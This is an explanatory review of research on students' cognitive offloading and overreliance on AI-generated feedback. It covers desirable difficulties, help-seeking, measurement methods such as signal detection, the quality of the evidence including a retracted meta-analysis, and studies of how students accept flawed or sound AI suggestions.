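# Cognitive offloading and overreliance on AI-generated feedback in students, and whether AI literacy instruction reduces them

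## What do cognitive offloading and overreliance mean when AI gives the feedback?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT can comment on a student's essay, program or worked solution within seconds. AI feedback means the comments, hints, corrections or suggested revisions that such a system gives on work a student has already begun. It differs from having AI do the work from the start, although a conversation can shift from one to the other in a single message. Teachers and researchers worry that students may hand over mental work they needed to do themselves, and that they may accept comments that are wrong. Psychologists call handing over mental work cognitive offloading. "Overreliance" usually means accepting wrong comments, but many writers use it for both worries.

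### Offloading, and when it costs something

In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define the term as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) also includes using a calculator and counting on one's fingers. Its interviewees see AI as new because it can take over an entire job, while a calculator takes over only the sums.

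Offloading often helps people. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, describe a laboratory task in which people drag circles off a screen in order and must remember to drag a few of them to a different side. People typically get 50 to 60 per cent of these right from memory, and 90 to 100 per cent when they set themselves reminders. In earlier work cited by Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, storing information on a device also improved people's memory for unrelated material.

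Their own three experiments, with 172 participants each, show that offloading can weaken memory. People copied arrangements of twelve pictures on a tablet, where the model and the copy were never visible together. They could memorise several pictures at a time or offload by repeatedly reopening the model. In the first experiment, half of the participants had to wait two seconds whenever they opened the model. They opened it less often and copied less well, but they remembered the pictures more accurately in a surprise test afterwards. In the second, warning people about the test did not remove the harm to memory. In the third, some participants had to offload as much as possible but knew that a test was coming, and they made up almost all of the loss. Remembering where a picture was is very different from learning to write, but the third experiment suggests that the outcome depends largely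 on what people do with the effort they save, not on the tool alone.

Whether offloading harms learning also depends on which work students hand over. A physics student who uses a calculator for arithmetic still practises physics, but a child who uses one in an arithmetic lesson does not practise arithmetic. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) call the harmful case "answer offloading", in which the student asks for the complete solution and so skips the practice the task was meant to give.

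The theory behind this predates chatbots. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) distinguish performance, which a teacher can observe during practice, from learning, the lasting change that shows only after a delay or in a new setting. Some conditions, such as spacing out study sessions or mixing topics, lower performance but improve learning. The Bjorks call these desirable difficulties. In an experiment they cite, students learned formulas for the volumes of solids either one type at a time or mixed together. A week later, the mixed group solved 63 per cent of new problems and the other group 20 per cent.

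Producing an answer oneself is also a desirable difficulty, and the one most relevant to AI feedback. Anyone who looks up a solution they could have worked out loses a chance to learn it. The Bjorks explain this with two kinds of memory strength. Retrieval strength is how easily something comes to mind now, and storage strength is how firmly it connects with the rest of what a person knows. Going over something adds little storage strength when it is already easy to access, as a correction on the screen is.

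However, Bjork and Bjork stress that difficulty helps only learners who have the background to respond to it. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, a review, argues that the benefit may also depend on how much the material already demands of working memory, the small store that holds information while people think. For a student who is badly stuck, the comment that saves more effort may therefore be the better one.

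### Judging one's own work, and asking for help

Deciding what to offload draws on metacognition, which means monitoring one's own understanding and acting on what one notices. Flavell (1979), in *Metacognition and cognitive monitoring*, distinguished people's beliefs about themselves, tasks and strategies from the feelings they have during a task, often about how well it is going. Both beliefs and feelings can mislead. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, people who doubted their memory set more reminders, even though their doubts were unrelated to how good their memory was.

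Learners tend to mistake ease for learning. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, report that people who had just learned better from mixed practice still believed that studying one category at a time had worked better for them. Even after the researchers told them that 90 per cent of people learn better from mixing, most kept that belief. This suggests that explaining the risks of AI to students may not change how they use it, though beliefs about study schedules may be harder to change than beliefs about a chatbot.

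Self-regulated learning means setting goals, choosing strategies, checking progress and adjusting without a teacher's prompting. *A Review of Self-regulated Learning* (Panadero, 2017) compares six models. In Barry Zimmerman's model, learners cycle through three phases. They plan the task, monitor their progress while doing it, and reflect on the result, which shapes their next plan. One experiment that Panadero cites in support of this model trained 50 college students in basketball free throws. Students scored better when their training covered more of the phases.

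Feedback enters this cycle mainly at the point of reflection, where a comment on a draft takes over some of the student's monitoring, a problem that a calculator does not raise. In *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the term metacognitive offloading for handing over planning, checking and evaluation along with the labour. A student who asks a chatbot whether her essay is any good, and does not assess it herself, has offloaded the judgement. Their proposal is theoretical, and a teacher's comments do the same thing to a degree. But a teacher comments only now and then, so the student has to judge her own work in between, whereas a student who can ask a chatbot at any time may never have to.

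Students also want different things from help. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, distinguished instrumental help-seeking, in which a student asks for just enough to carry on alone, such as a hint or an explanation, from executive help-seeking, in which the student wants somebody else to solve the problem. Researchers still use this distinction. Nelson-Le Gall accepted that some problems call for executive help-seeking, and saw harm in continually relying on others for more than one needs. Wosnitza, Labitzke and colleagues (2014), in *Consistently inconsistent*, explain that a student who asks for the answer can complete the assignment but is as dependent as before when a similar difficulty comes up.

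Executive help-seeking was common well before generative AI. Education Week (2011) reported on studies of students who used a tutoring program that offered hints. No more than 30 per cent asked for help; the rest kept trying on their own, even after five or six errors in a row. Of those who did open the hints, 82 per cent clicked through without stopping to read them until they reached the answer. Nelson-Le Gall's review discusses at length the embarrassment of asking a person for help. A chatbot presumably reduces that embarrassment, which may encourage students who would never have raised a hand, but it also makes asking for the whole answer less embarrassing.

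### Two senses of overreliance

In the first sense, overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong or unsuitable. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*. They also define underreliance as rejecting output that is correct and useful, and appropriate reliance as accepting sound suggestions and rejecting flawed ones. All three depend on whether the student's decision matches the quality of a particular suggestion.

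In the second sense, overreliance means depending on correct feedback so much that the student never learns the skill. Maier and colleagues point out that most research on reliance is about how people should treat advice that may be wrong, whereas in learning even correct help can reduce how much a student thinks.

Suppose a chatbot corrects the comma errors in a student's essays for a whole term. Every correction is right, and she accepts them all. By the first definition she did not overrely on the chatbot, because it made no flawed suggestions for her to reject. But when she sits an exam without it, the comma errors come back. A student may also overrely by that definition and still learn something about the topic, by thinking hard about a bad suggestion before accepting it for reasons that seem good.

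The two problems can occur separately, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. Teaching students that AI systems invent references should help against wrong feedback, but it gives them no obvious reason to hold back from accepting a correction they know is right. Overreliance on correct feedback is also harder to define, because it depends on what the student is supposed to be learning. Few physics teachers would mind if a student let AI fix the comma errors in a physics report, but in a writing course punctuation is part of the subject.

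### What changes when the comments come from an AI system

Feedback shows students how far their work is from its aim, and it helps only if they use it, in this draft or a later one. Uptake is what a student does with a comment, which may be to adopt, adapt, reject or ignore it. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes academic writing as repeated evaluation and revision, in which students often need detailed, personal feedback. Instructors are good at giving this feedback, and especially at identifying what a student should fix first, but it takes them a long time, so students get little of it.

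AI removes that shortage by giving students feedback immediately and as often as they ask, which helps those who would otherwise wait two weeks for a margin note. But more feedback may not always be better. Matuschak's *Desirable difficulties, after Bjork* summarises Robert Bjork's 1994 list of helpful difficulties, which includes giving feedback less often, for instance once after a batch of trials or at a rate that falls over time. The experiments behind that list long predate chatbots, so they only give reason to suspect that the same holds for AI feedback.

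AI feedback is also fluent, whether or not it is good. Tao and colleagues note that it compares well with a teacher's on grammar and clarity, but that researchers disagree about its quality on content and argument. AI systems sometimes invent references or point out faults that do not exist, and a polished tone can make these comments look credible. Fluency matters even when the feedback is correct, because, as Fan and colleagues warn, a learner may credit a smooth result to her own ability, become more confident, and rely on the AI more the next time.

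According to Tao and colleagues, commercial assistants typically return a long list of suggested revisions and then offer to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while accepting only some of the suggestions means judging and acting on each one separately. A teacher who writes "unclear" in a margin gives the student no such option, because someone still has to write the clearer sentence. Tao and colleagues add that a writer who accepts everything gives up some control over what she says and how she says it, a loss that neither sense of overreliance covers.

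### One weak paragraph, three comments

Take a student who has written this:

> Schools should start later in the morning. Teenagers are tired at eight o'clock. One school moved its first lesson to nine, and grades went up the next year. This proves that a later start improves grades.

The weakness is in the last two sentences. Grades rose after the change, but the paragraph gives no reason to think that they rose because of it. An AI system could respond in any of these ways:

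- (a) A question: "What else might have changed at that school during the year?"
- (b) An explanation of the fault: "A rise after the change does not show that the change caused it. New teachers or an easier exam could have had the same effect. You need a comparison with schools that kept the earlier start."
- (c) A rewritten paragraph: "A later start may help teenagers to learn. When one school moved its first lesson to nine, grades rose the next year. New teachers or an easier exam could also explain the rise, so the case would be stronger if grades had stayed flat at similar schools that still began at eight."

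Repairing the paragraph takes five mental steps, and the comments divide them differently between the student and the AI.

| Step | (a) Question | (b) Explanation | (c) Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | AI | AI | AI |
| Work out what the fault is | Student, with a hint | AI | AI |
| Decide how to repair it | Student | Mostly AI | AI |
| Write the repair | Student | Student | AI |
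| Check the result | Student | Student | Student, or nobody |

The question leaves the student the most practice, provided she can answer it. If she hasn't learned that two things can happen together without one causing the other, she may just add a sentence about the weather and move on. In that case the difficulty is undesirable, and (b) would teach her more. She could also learn from the rewrite by comparing it with her own version, working out why "proves" was removed, and then closing the window and writing the paragraph again from memory. But the comment doesn't require her to do this, and accepting the rewrite is quicker.

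The top row is the same in every column. Even the question points the student to the weak spot, so none of the comments gives her practice in finding one in an unmarked draft, which is the first thing she will have to do in an exam.

Both senses of overreliance can follow from (c). If the rewrite had cited a nonexistent study of start times and she had kept the citation, she would have accepted wrong feedback. The rewrite above contains no such error. Suppose she accepts it, hands in a better essay, and a week later writes that a rise in test scores after a school banned phones proves the ban worked. She has then relied too much on correct feedback.

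## How can a study tell overreliance from useful help?

Whether researchers find useful help or overreliance depends a good deal on what they measure and when. The student who accepted a rewritten paragraph about school start times handed in a better essay, and anyone who marked only that essay would conclude that the AI feedback had helped her. They would miss the mistake she made about phone bans a week later.

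### What each kind of measurement can show

Work done with AI shows what a student and an AI system can produce together. That may be all an employer wants to know, but it is poor evidence of learning, because the improvement may have come from the AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) discusses the extreme case, in which someone pastes the task into an assistant, sends back the reply and scores as well as a skilled user, so the score measures the AI.

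The same problem affects studies of feedback, because a revised draft incorporates the feedback. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a review from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, summarises an experiment by Lu and colleagues with 354 economics undergraduates. Some of the students' teaching assistants could use comments suggested by an AI system. Students who received the AI-assisted comments wrote better revisions but did not score significantly higher on a later test. The better revisions show that students used the comments, but not that they could manage without them next time.

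A test taken without AI is the most direct check on whether students have come to depend on correct feedback. It still needs a comparison group that practised without AI, because a low mark may only mean that the test was hard. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a course at Brown University where students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home midterm, with AI supposedly banned, and 49 per cent on a supervised final. Heavy AI use on the midterm would explain the gap, but the final may have been harder, and many students had dropped the course by then.

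Students can also do well on an unaided test because the material is fresh and forget it soon after, so a delayed test is a better measure of what they retain. In a study by Barcaui that Walker and colleagues include, 85 Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later, on which the ChatGPT group did worse. A transfer task checks whether students have learned a skill or only remembered an answer. Oreopoulos and colleagues gave an AI tutor to some of 6,997 American pupils on a mathematics platform. Among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, those with the tutor did better on one item they had practised, but not on the broader test.

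Activity logs record what students typed, which suggestions they accepted and how long they took. In one group in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who accepted all eight AI suggestions on their draft spent a median of 53 seconds deciding, while the others spent 120. This suggests careless acceptance, but students who agreed with every suggestion would also decide quickly. Logs are much more informative when researchers know which suggestions were correct. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) sorted students' conversations with ChatGPT during a quiz by whether the AI was correct, whether the student followed it and whether the final answer was right. In 14.6 per cent of attempts, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, which is underreliance that a count of accepted suggestions would not show.

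Self-report is the easiest measure to collect but the weakest for this purpose. Pitts and colleagues asked 50 programming students how much they had overrelied on an AI assistant, and compared the answers with how often they had actually followed its flawed advice. The correlation was 0.355, so students' ratings accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation in their behaviour. Students can also be wrong about what helps them. Kreijkes and colleagues, in another study from the Stanford review, found that 14- and 15-year-olds in England preferred a chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, although those who used only the chatbot learned least. To measure motivation or trust, however, researchers have little alternative to asking students.

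### Compared with what?

Students who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. They may be busier, weaker in the subject or more ambitious, and any of these could explain a difference in their marks. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign students to groups by chance, so that the groups start out similar on average. In a quasi-experiment, researchers don't assign students at random, so they look for the most similar comparison group they can find or adjust for the differences statistically.

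Random assignment can't isolate the effect of AI if the groups' treatment differs in more than one way. If one group gets AI feedback and the other gets none, a gain may show only that feedback is useful. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) describes this fault in many studies of ChatGPT, where the comparison group got no equivalent help. A teacher who wants to know whether to replace her own comments with AI feedback needs a study that compares AI feedback with a teacher's. A study of overreliance may need two versions of the same AI system, one that gives hints and one that gives answers.

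Trials also tend to be brief and artificial. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, discusses a working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu that follows ordinary AI use for far longer than most experiments do. It uses records from about 27,000 Chinese secondary students, including monthly closed-book tests. But the students decided for themselves when and how to use AI, so the researchers had to separate the effect of AI from differences between students who took it up and those who didn't.

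### Effect sizes and odds ratios

Studies use different tests, so researchers convert differences between groups to a common unit. An effect size, written *d* or *g*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. If one class averages 65 on an exam, another averages 60, and the standard deviation is 10 points, *d* is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the stronger class would score higher than about 69 per cent of students in the weaker class. *g* is *d* with a small correction for small samples.

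Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback*, pooled 41 studies and found an effect of *g* = 0.25 in favour of AI feedback, with an uncertainty interval from −0.11 to 0.60. This range includes both a slight disadvantage and a clear advantage for AI feedback, so the result doesn't show that the two are equal.

Researchers often report odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a student accepts a suggestion. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In a study by Tao and colleagues, students who had to write a reason for each decision to accept or reject a suggestion accepted 41 per cent of the flawed ones, against 65 per cent among students who only had to choose. The odds are 0.69 and 1.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.37. The study's statistical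 model, which allows for some students being more accepting than others, gives a ratio of 0.27, or 73 per cent lower odds. The share of flawed suggestions accepted was only a little over a third lower, so 73 per cent lower odds doesn't mean 73 per cent fewer flawed suggestions accepted.

### Better judgement or just more caution?

A hypothetical student sees 20 AI suggestions on her work, 10 sound and 10 flawed. Before an AI literacy lesson that aims to stop students from accepting wrong feedback, she accepts 9 of the sound suggestions and 6 of the flawed ones. The lesson might make her warier of everything the AI suggests, or it might teach her to spot the flaws.

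Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, separates these two changes. Its sensitivity index, *d'* (pronounced "d prime"), is

*d'* = z(share of sound suggestions accepted) − z(share of flawed suggestions accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A student who accepts sound and flawed suggestions equally often has a *d'* of zero, however many she accepts. Despite the similar name, *d'* is not the effect size *d*.

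| | Sound accepted, of 10 | Flawed accepted, of 10 | *d'* | Right decisions, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 9 | 6 | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.0 | 13 |
| After a lesson that only makes her cautious | 7 | 3 | 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.0 | 14 |
| After a lesson that improves her judgement | 9 | 3 | 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.8 | 16 |

The number of flawed suggestions accepted halves in both cases, so researchers who counted only those would rate the two lessons as equally good. But the cautious student is no better at telling good suggestions from bad. She has become more reluctant to accept any suggestion, and now rejects three sound ones instead of one.

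Her number of right decisions still rises from 13 to 14, so this measure can also mislead. It also depends on the proportion of suggestions that are accurate. Pitts and colleagues used 8 accurate and 6 misleading recommendations and measured appropriate reliance as the percentage of right decisions. A student who followed every recommendation without reading it would have scored 57 per cent.

The mix of sound and flawed suggestions also matters outside the laboratory. Half of the suggestions the made-up student saw were flawed, far more than one would hope for from a feedback tool. Suppose instead that 1 suggestion in 20 is flawed and that she sees 200 over a term. At the same rates, the lesson in caution would lead her to accept 3 fewer flawed suggestions and 38 fewer sound ones. That might be worthwhile if the flawed ones were invented references and the sound ones were comma corrections,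 but usually it would not be.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to more than 41,000 decisions in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It examined cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first judgement, since accepting advice people already agree with is hardly reliance. People switched to the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. They were poor at telling good advice from bad and, on the whole, too reluctant to take it, so people do not always lean towards accepting AI advice. However, these tasks had yes-or-no answers that people could attempt first, and students reading comments on an essay may well behave differently.

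Ten suggestions of each kind are too few to judge one student by *d'*. If the student in the last row had turned down one more sound suggestion, her *d'* would have fallen from 1.8 to 1.4, so researchers need many decisions or many students. The formula also gives no finite value for a student who accepts all ten sound suggestions, because z of 100 per cent is infinite. A common fix is to add a half to the number accepted and one to the total.

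Researchers also have to decide which suggestions count as sound. Tao and colleagues planned the types of flaw in advance, such as fictitious references, and had the AI model GPT-4.1 write the suggestions for each draft. But they point out that the value of a sound suggestion can depend on what the student wants to say, so a student who rejects one may have a good reason.

*d'* covers only the acceptance of wrong feedback. Researchers still need an unaided test to find out whether students rely too much on correct feedback.

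### How much good evidence is there?

Few of the many studies of AI in education can show cause and effect. By the end of June 2026 the Stanford repository held 1,686 papers, of which Walker and colleagues judged 52 to be strong causal evidence. They had accepted 20 of these for an earlier review. For the update they started with 868 new papers, of which 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. A language model screened most of those, researchers read 97, and 32 passed. The repository also collects descriptive studies and literature reviews, so the low share doesn't mean that all the other papers are poor. The reviewers warn that the automated screening may have rejected some good papers, and that they may have missed others published only in journals.

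Most of the new studies took place in universities or other settings outside schools, and only five of those on tools for students were in American schools. When studies included follow-up tests, these often came within about a week, and the reviewers could not yet tell whether gains last. They conclude that AI is more promising when students use it to explain ideas, guide practice or comment on their own work than when they use it to produce the work, though neither use helps consistently. They do not attribute this difference to the type of use, because the studies also differ in their tools, tasks and students.

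Deming read 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative results. He began the year as a sceptic and became more optimistic after reading them.

Such a count is less informative than it looks because it gives a trial with 22 students the same weight as one with 7,000, and a tiny benefit the same weight as a large one. It also mixes studies of different questions, such as whether AI beats a textbook and whether one chatbot beats another. If the count sorts studies by statistical significance, it can also make small studies with similar results appear to conflict. *Why vote-counting is bad* gives an example of three studies that all estimate an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations in the same direction, but only one of the results is significant.

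A count can also mislead if disappointing results are never released. Deming checked for this by looking at 14 studies whose authors had registered their plans in advance. Nine of them (64 per cent) were positive, almost the same share as in the full set. That is mildly reassuring, but with only 14 studies the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to over 80 per cent. He also started from released results, so his check would miss any registered study that researchers never wrote up.

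Meta-analysis, which pools effect sizes and gives larger studies more weight, avoids some of these faults, but it can't correct for poor data. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*. They reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by *g* = 0.867, which would put the average ChatGPT user ahead of about 81 per cent of the comparison group. The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, citing discrepancies in the analysis that undermined the editor's confidence in it, but gave no specifics. By then, readers had opened the paper 492,000 times, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026).

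*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* reports many errors in the data Wang and Fan took from the original studies. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* finds that the benefits largely vanish after correcting for missing unfavourable results.

Lawson and colleagues checked the studies included in the meta-analysis and found a duplicate, a retracted article, an article that did not compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and another meta-analysis. They also examined 46 comparisons between students with and without ChatGPT. Only three clearly gave both groups the same kind of teaching, the same practice for the test and the same time. Many articles described their methods in too little detail to judge, and counting every unclear case as meeting these conditions would raise the total to 29. In eight comparisons,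 the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test, so the meta-analysis counted work done with AI available as learning performance.

ChatGPT may still help, but the figure of 0.867 is not a reliable guide to how much. Lawson and colleagues also audited a meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which reported *g* = 0.70 and has much the same weaknesses. Only six of its 63 comparisons clearly met all three conditions.

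František Bartoš and colleagues, in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), examined the wider literature, with 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. They found severe publication bias, and correcting for it cut the average effect to 0.196, about a third of its uncorrected size. Deming's set of mostly randomised trials is probably better than this pool, which includes studies from before ChatGPT, so the correction may weaken the case for his optimism less than it reduced the average. But even a trustworthy average would be of limited use to a teacher, because Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could fall anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9, or from severe harm to enormous benefit.

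## Do students judge AI feedback before they act on it?

Studies of ordinary use find a good deal of real checking, but they also find students who skim AI suggestions and ignore them, and students who accept them all without reading them. Neither of these last two groups judges the feedback. Accepting everything is the riskier habit because it may add the AI's mistakes to the student's essay, whereas ignoring the suggestions loses only whatever help they offered.

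### Feedback that students don't use

In a University of Twente study, *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*, Farrokhnia, Latifi and colleagues (2026) had 70 graduate students write an argumentative essay and then revise it. They randomly assigned each student to feedback from a teacher, from an AI system given a plain instruction, or from an AI system told to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). They scored both the feedback and the essays with a rubric that drew on Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which divides an argument into parts such as a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them.

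Step-by-step prompting produced better feedback than the plain instruction or the teachers did. But the students who received it did not improve their essays significantly more, and the teachers' feedback led to comparable gains. This is a weaker result than finding that students revised less. With about 23 students in each group, the study was likely to detect only a large difference (around *d* = 0.8), so the AI feedback could have been moderately more or less effective than the teachers'.

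The researchers conclude that students' engagement with feedback matters as well as its quality. This is plausible, but comments that score well on a rubric may also be hard to act on in a single revision. *Teacher, peer, or AI?* (Weidlich et al., 2025) found a larger gap. Students rated teacher feedback as less fair and harder to accept than AI feedback, and said they were less willing to revise in response. Yet teacher feedback improved their work the most and AI feedback the least, so students' opinions of feedback may be a poor guide to how they will use it.

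Students also left some feedback unused before chatbots existed. *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* reports that learners typically adopt about half of the suggestions from automated writing tools. In one study it cites, students corrected about 57 per cent of the errors Grammarly flagged.

Students who ignore AI feedback need different help from those who accept it blindly. A warning that AI makes mistakes might help a student who accepts everything, but it gives a student who ignores sound comments another reason to do so.

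Leaving a comment unused can also be a reasonable choice. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence, Peer, and Instructor Feedback Across Scientific Communication Assignments* asked 49 biology students why they had rejected AI suggestions, and they could give several reasons. Twenty-seven said that a suggestion conflicted with other feedback, 18 that it was inaccurate and 14 that it did not match the marking rubric. Only 8 mentioned lack of time. Students may prefer to report a respectable reason, but the most common answer suggests that other feedback helps them judge the AI's, and a student working alone with a chatbot has no other feedback to compare.

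### Accepting without checking

The closest observation of students accepting AI feedback is Du and Chen's (2026) *Exploring English for academic purposes learners’ engagement with ChatGPT-4 in academic writing*. Eight students at a private language institute in China recorded their screens while revising their essays with ChatGPT. Within 48 hours they watched the recordings and explained their decisions. They accepted 246 of 316 suggestions (78 per cent), and individual rates ranged from 64 to 92 per cent.

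Du and Chen mention students accepting suggestions with little sign of checking them, but they quote only one such account. The student said that she had paid for a subscription and clicked "accept, accept" for everything. Other researchers have since cited her words as something that "students" reported. She accepted 24 of her 26 suggestions and called the process meaningless because "I would inevitably make the same mistakes in my next writing session". Her complaint is about relying too much on correct feedback, from which she expected to learn nothing.

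Five of the eight students checked at least some suggestions against what they already knew or against other sources. One refused to replace a dash with a colon because sample essays he had read on an official website used dashes the same way. Revision sessions averaged 58 minutes, so students were hardly rushing through the suggestions.

Students in Du and Chen's study accepted 119 of 137 suggestions (87 per cent) on larger matters such as content and structure, but only 127 of 179 (71 per cent) on language. One student made 14 of the 52 rejections on language, but the gap remains without that student. Du and Chen suggest that students accept language corrections more mechanically than suggestions on larger matters, but these counts don't clearly support that. Students may find it easier to challenge a language correction than a comment on their argument.

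A study of eight volunteers can show that a behaviour exists and how students explain it, but not how common it is. These volunteers may also have checked ChatGPT's suggestions more than usual, because they knew researchers would watch the recordings and had attended a one-hour seminar on using ChatGPT that covered choosing among its suggestions. And because nobody recorded which suggestions were sound, we can't tell from the 78 per cent acceptance rate whether the students used good judgement.

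In a larger study of 156 students in Pakistan by Mujeeb and colleagues (2026), cited by Tao and colleagues, 35 per cent (about 55 students) reported accepting AI suggestions on their academic English without critical evaluation. This figure doesn't show what share of suggestions students accepted uncritically, since someone who does this once a month and someone who always does it could give the same answer. Students who are embarrassed by the habit may also deny it, and those who never notice it can't report it.

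Students' behaviour in the experiment by Tao and colleagues happens to give a similar figure. In the group that simply accepted or rejected each suggestion, 20 of 65 students accepted all eight, including four that the researchers had made flawed. The group accepted 65 per cent of the flawed suggestions, but the researchers warn against treating this as a real-world rate, because AI systems normally produce far fewer flaws.

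Some evidence covers students' use of AI more generally. *How to Design Around Cognitive Offloading* (Hardman, 2026) describes a study in which Yiran Cui and colleagues had 24 students go through 120 of their real AI conversations and explain the reasoning behind each of their 688 messages. The researchers then coded the kind of thinking it showed. In 127 messages, or 18 per cent, students used AI in place of their own thinking, for example by pasting in an assignment and taking the result. None of those messages showed a student judging ideas or building on them, but this is true almost by definition, because a student who judges the output is no longer using AI as a replacement. Much of this use was also answer offloading, so it is weak evidence of how students treat comments on a draft.

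*Exploring Critical Engagement with GAI in Academic Writing* examined 102 prompts from 41 undergraduates revising with ChatGPT and found that most engaged at a shallow to moderate level. Prompts are an incomplete record, though, because a student can think hard about a suggestion without typing anything about it.

### What would a student have to catch?

Tao and colleagues used four kinds of flaw common in AI feedback. The table illustrates them with invented feedback on the earlier paragraph arguing that schools should start later.

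| Flaw | Example of a flawed suggestion | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented theory or reference | "Cite the Morning Readiness Theory, which proves that teenagers learn best after nine." | Looking it up, or knowing the field |
| Advice that ignores the assignment | "Add national figures on how long teachers sleep." | Keeping the task in mind |
| Faulty inference | "Since grades rose after the change, you can rule out an easier exam." | Following the logic |
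| Wrong genre | "Begin with a history of school timetables and put your claim at the end." | Knowing how this kind of text works |

Spotting these flaws takes different skills, and students were not equally good at it. In the group that had to give reasons, most students who rejected the faulty inference identified the error. For the invented theory, 24 students objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 questioned whether the theory was true. A student who rejects an invented theory because it contradicts her hypothesis would presumably accept one that supports it.

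Yu (2025) reports further flaws in *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment*, drawing on a synthesis of 33 research reviews. AI systems misread students' answers, applied criteria that did not exist and described structures that were not in the work. Students can catch these errors by rereading their drafts and the instructions, without special knowledge. ChatGPT's feedback also often failed to show which problems mattered most, and overwhelmed students with comments. Even if every comment is correct, a student who works through them in order could spend her time fixing commas and leave major problems in her argument.

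Tao and colleagues provide limited evidence of how often such flaws occur when nobody plants them. They checked the suggestions for 19 students, including 76 that were meant to be sound. Five of these 76 had faults: three overstated a theory, one proposed an unsuitable analysis and one criticised a writing problem that the draft did not have. If 7 per cent of suggestions are faulty and the faults occur independently, about two in five lists of eight suggestions will contain at least one fault. The sample is tiny, most of the faults were mild, and newer models than the GPT-4.1 used here may well make fewer. But rarer flaws may also be harder to catch, because a student who has found nothing wrong in fifty suggestions has little reason to check the next one carefully.

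### Why do students accept flawed feedback?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. The term describes this behaviour more than it explains it, and not all unchecked acceptance is a bias. In *Navigating AI feedback in translation training*, students almost always accepted corrections of clear errors, such as a missing plural "-s". They reasonably assumed that the AI was good at grammar, but extending the same trust to its references or its interpretation of an argument would be a problem.

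Berger and colleagues found that people who had already made their own judgement were too reluctant to take AI advice. A student who has written a draft may still have no opinion about what is wrong with it. This could make her more willing to accept the AI's assessment, though none of these studies tests that.

There is little evidence on whether fluent wording persuades students to accept AI feedback. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, some students who accepted the badly structured proposal gave the AI's claims of better "flow" or "readability" as their reasons, which suggests the wording had persuaded them. But students can distinguish clarity from accuracy. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence-Generated Feedback for Pharmacy Students*, 148 students rated AI comments on their drafts. Depending on the section of the assignment, 62 to 76 per cent agreed that the comments were clear,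 but only 35 to 54 per cent agreed that they were accurate. A proper test would give students the same flawed comment in polished and in clumsy wording.

Weak subject knowledge seems the most obvious cause, since students can't easily spot errors in material they don't understand. Students who recognised the invented theory often drew on what they knew about learning. Pitts and colleagues looked for such a link among their 50 programming students at the University of Florida. Each student worked through 14 Python problems with a chatbot whose flawed recommendations contained errors such as a wrong loop condition or a missing bracket. Beforehand, students rated their programming knowledge, confidence, enjoyment of thinking about programming problems, AI literacy, trust in AI and worries about it.

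Students who rated their programming knowledge higher made more correct decisions about the chatbot's advice (a correlation of 0.37), mainly because they rejected fewer helpful recommendations (−0.44). Neither knowledge nor any of the other five measures correlated significantly with following flawed recommendations. With 50 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so knowledge may still offer some protection against bad advice that this study was too small to detect. Some students probably also misjudged how much they knew.

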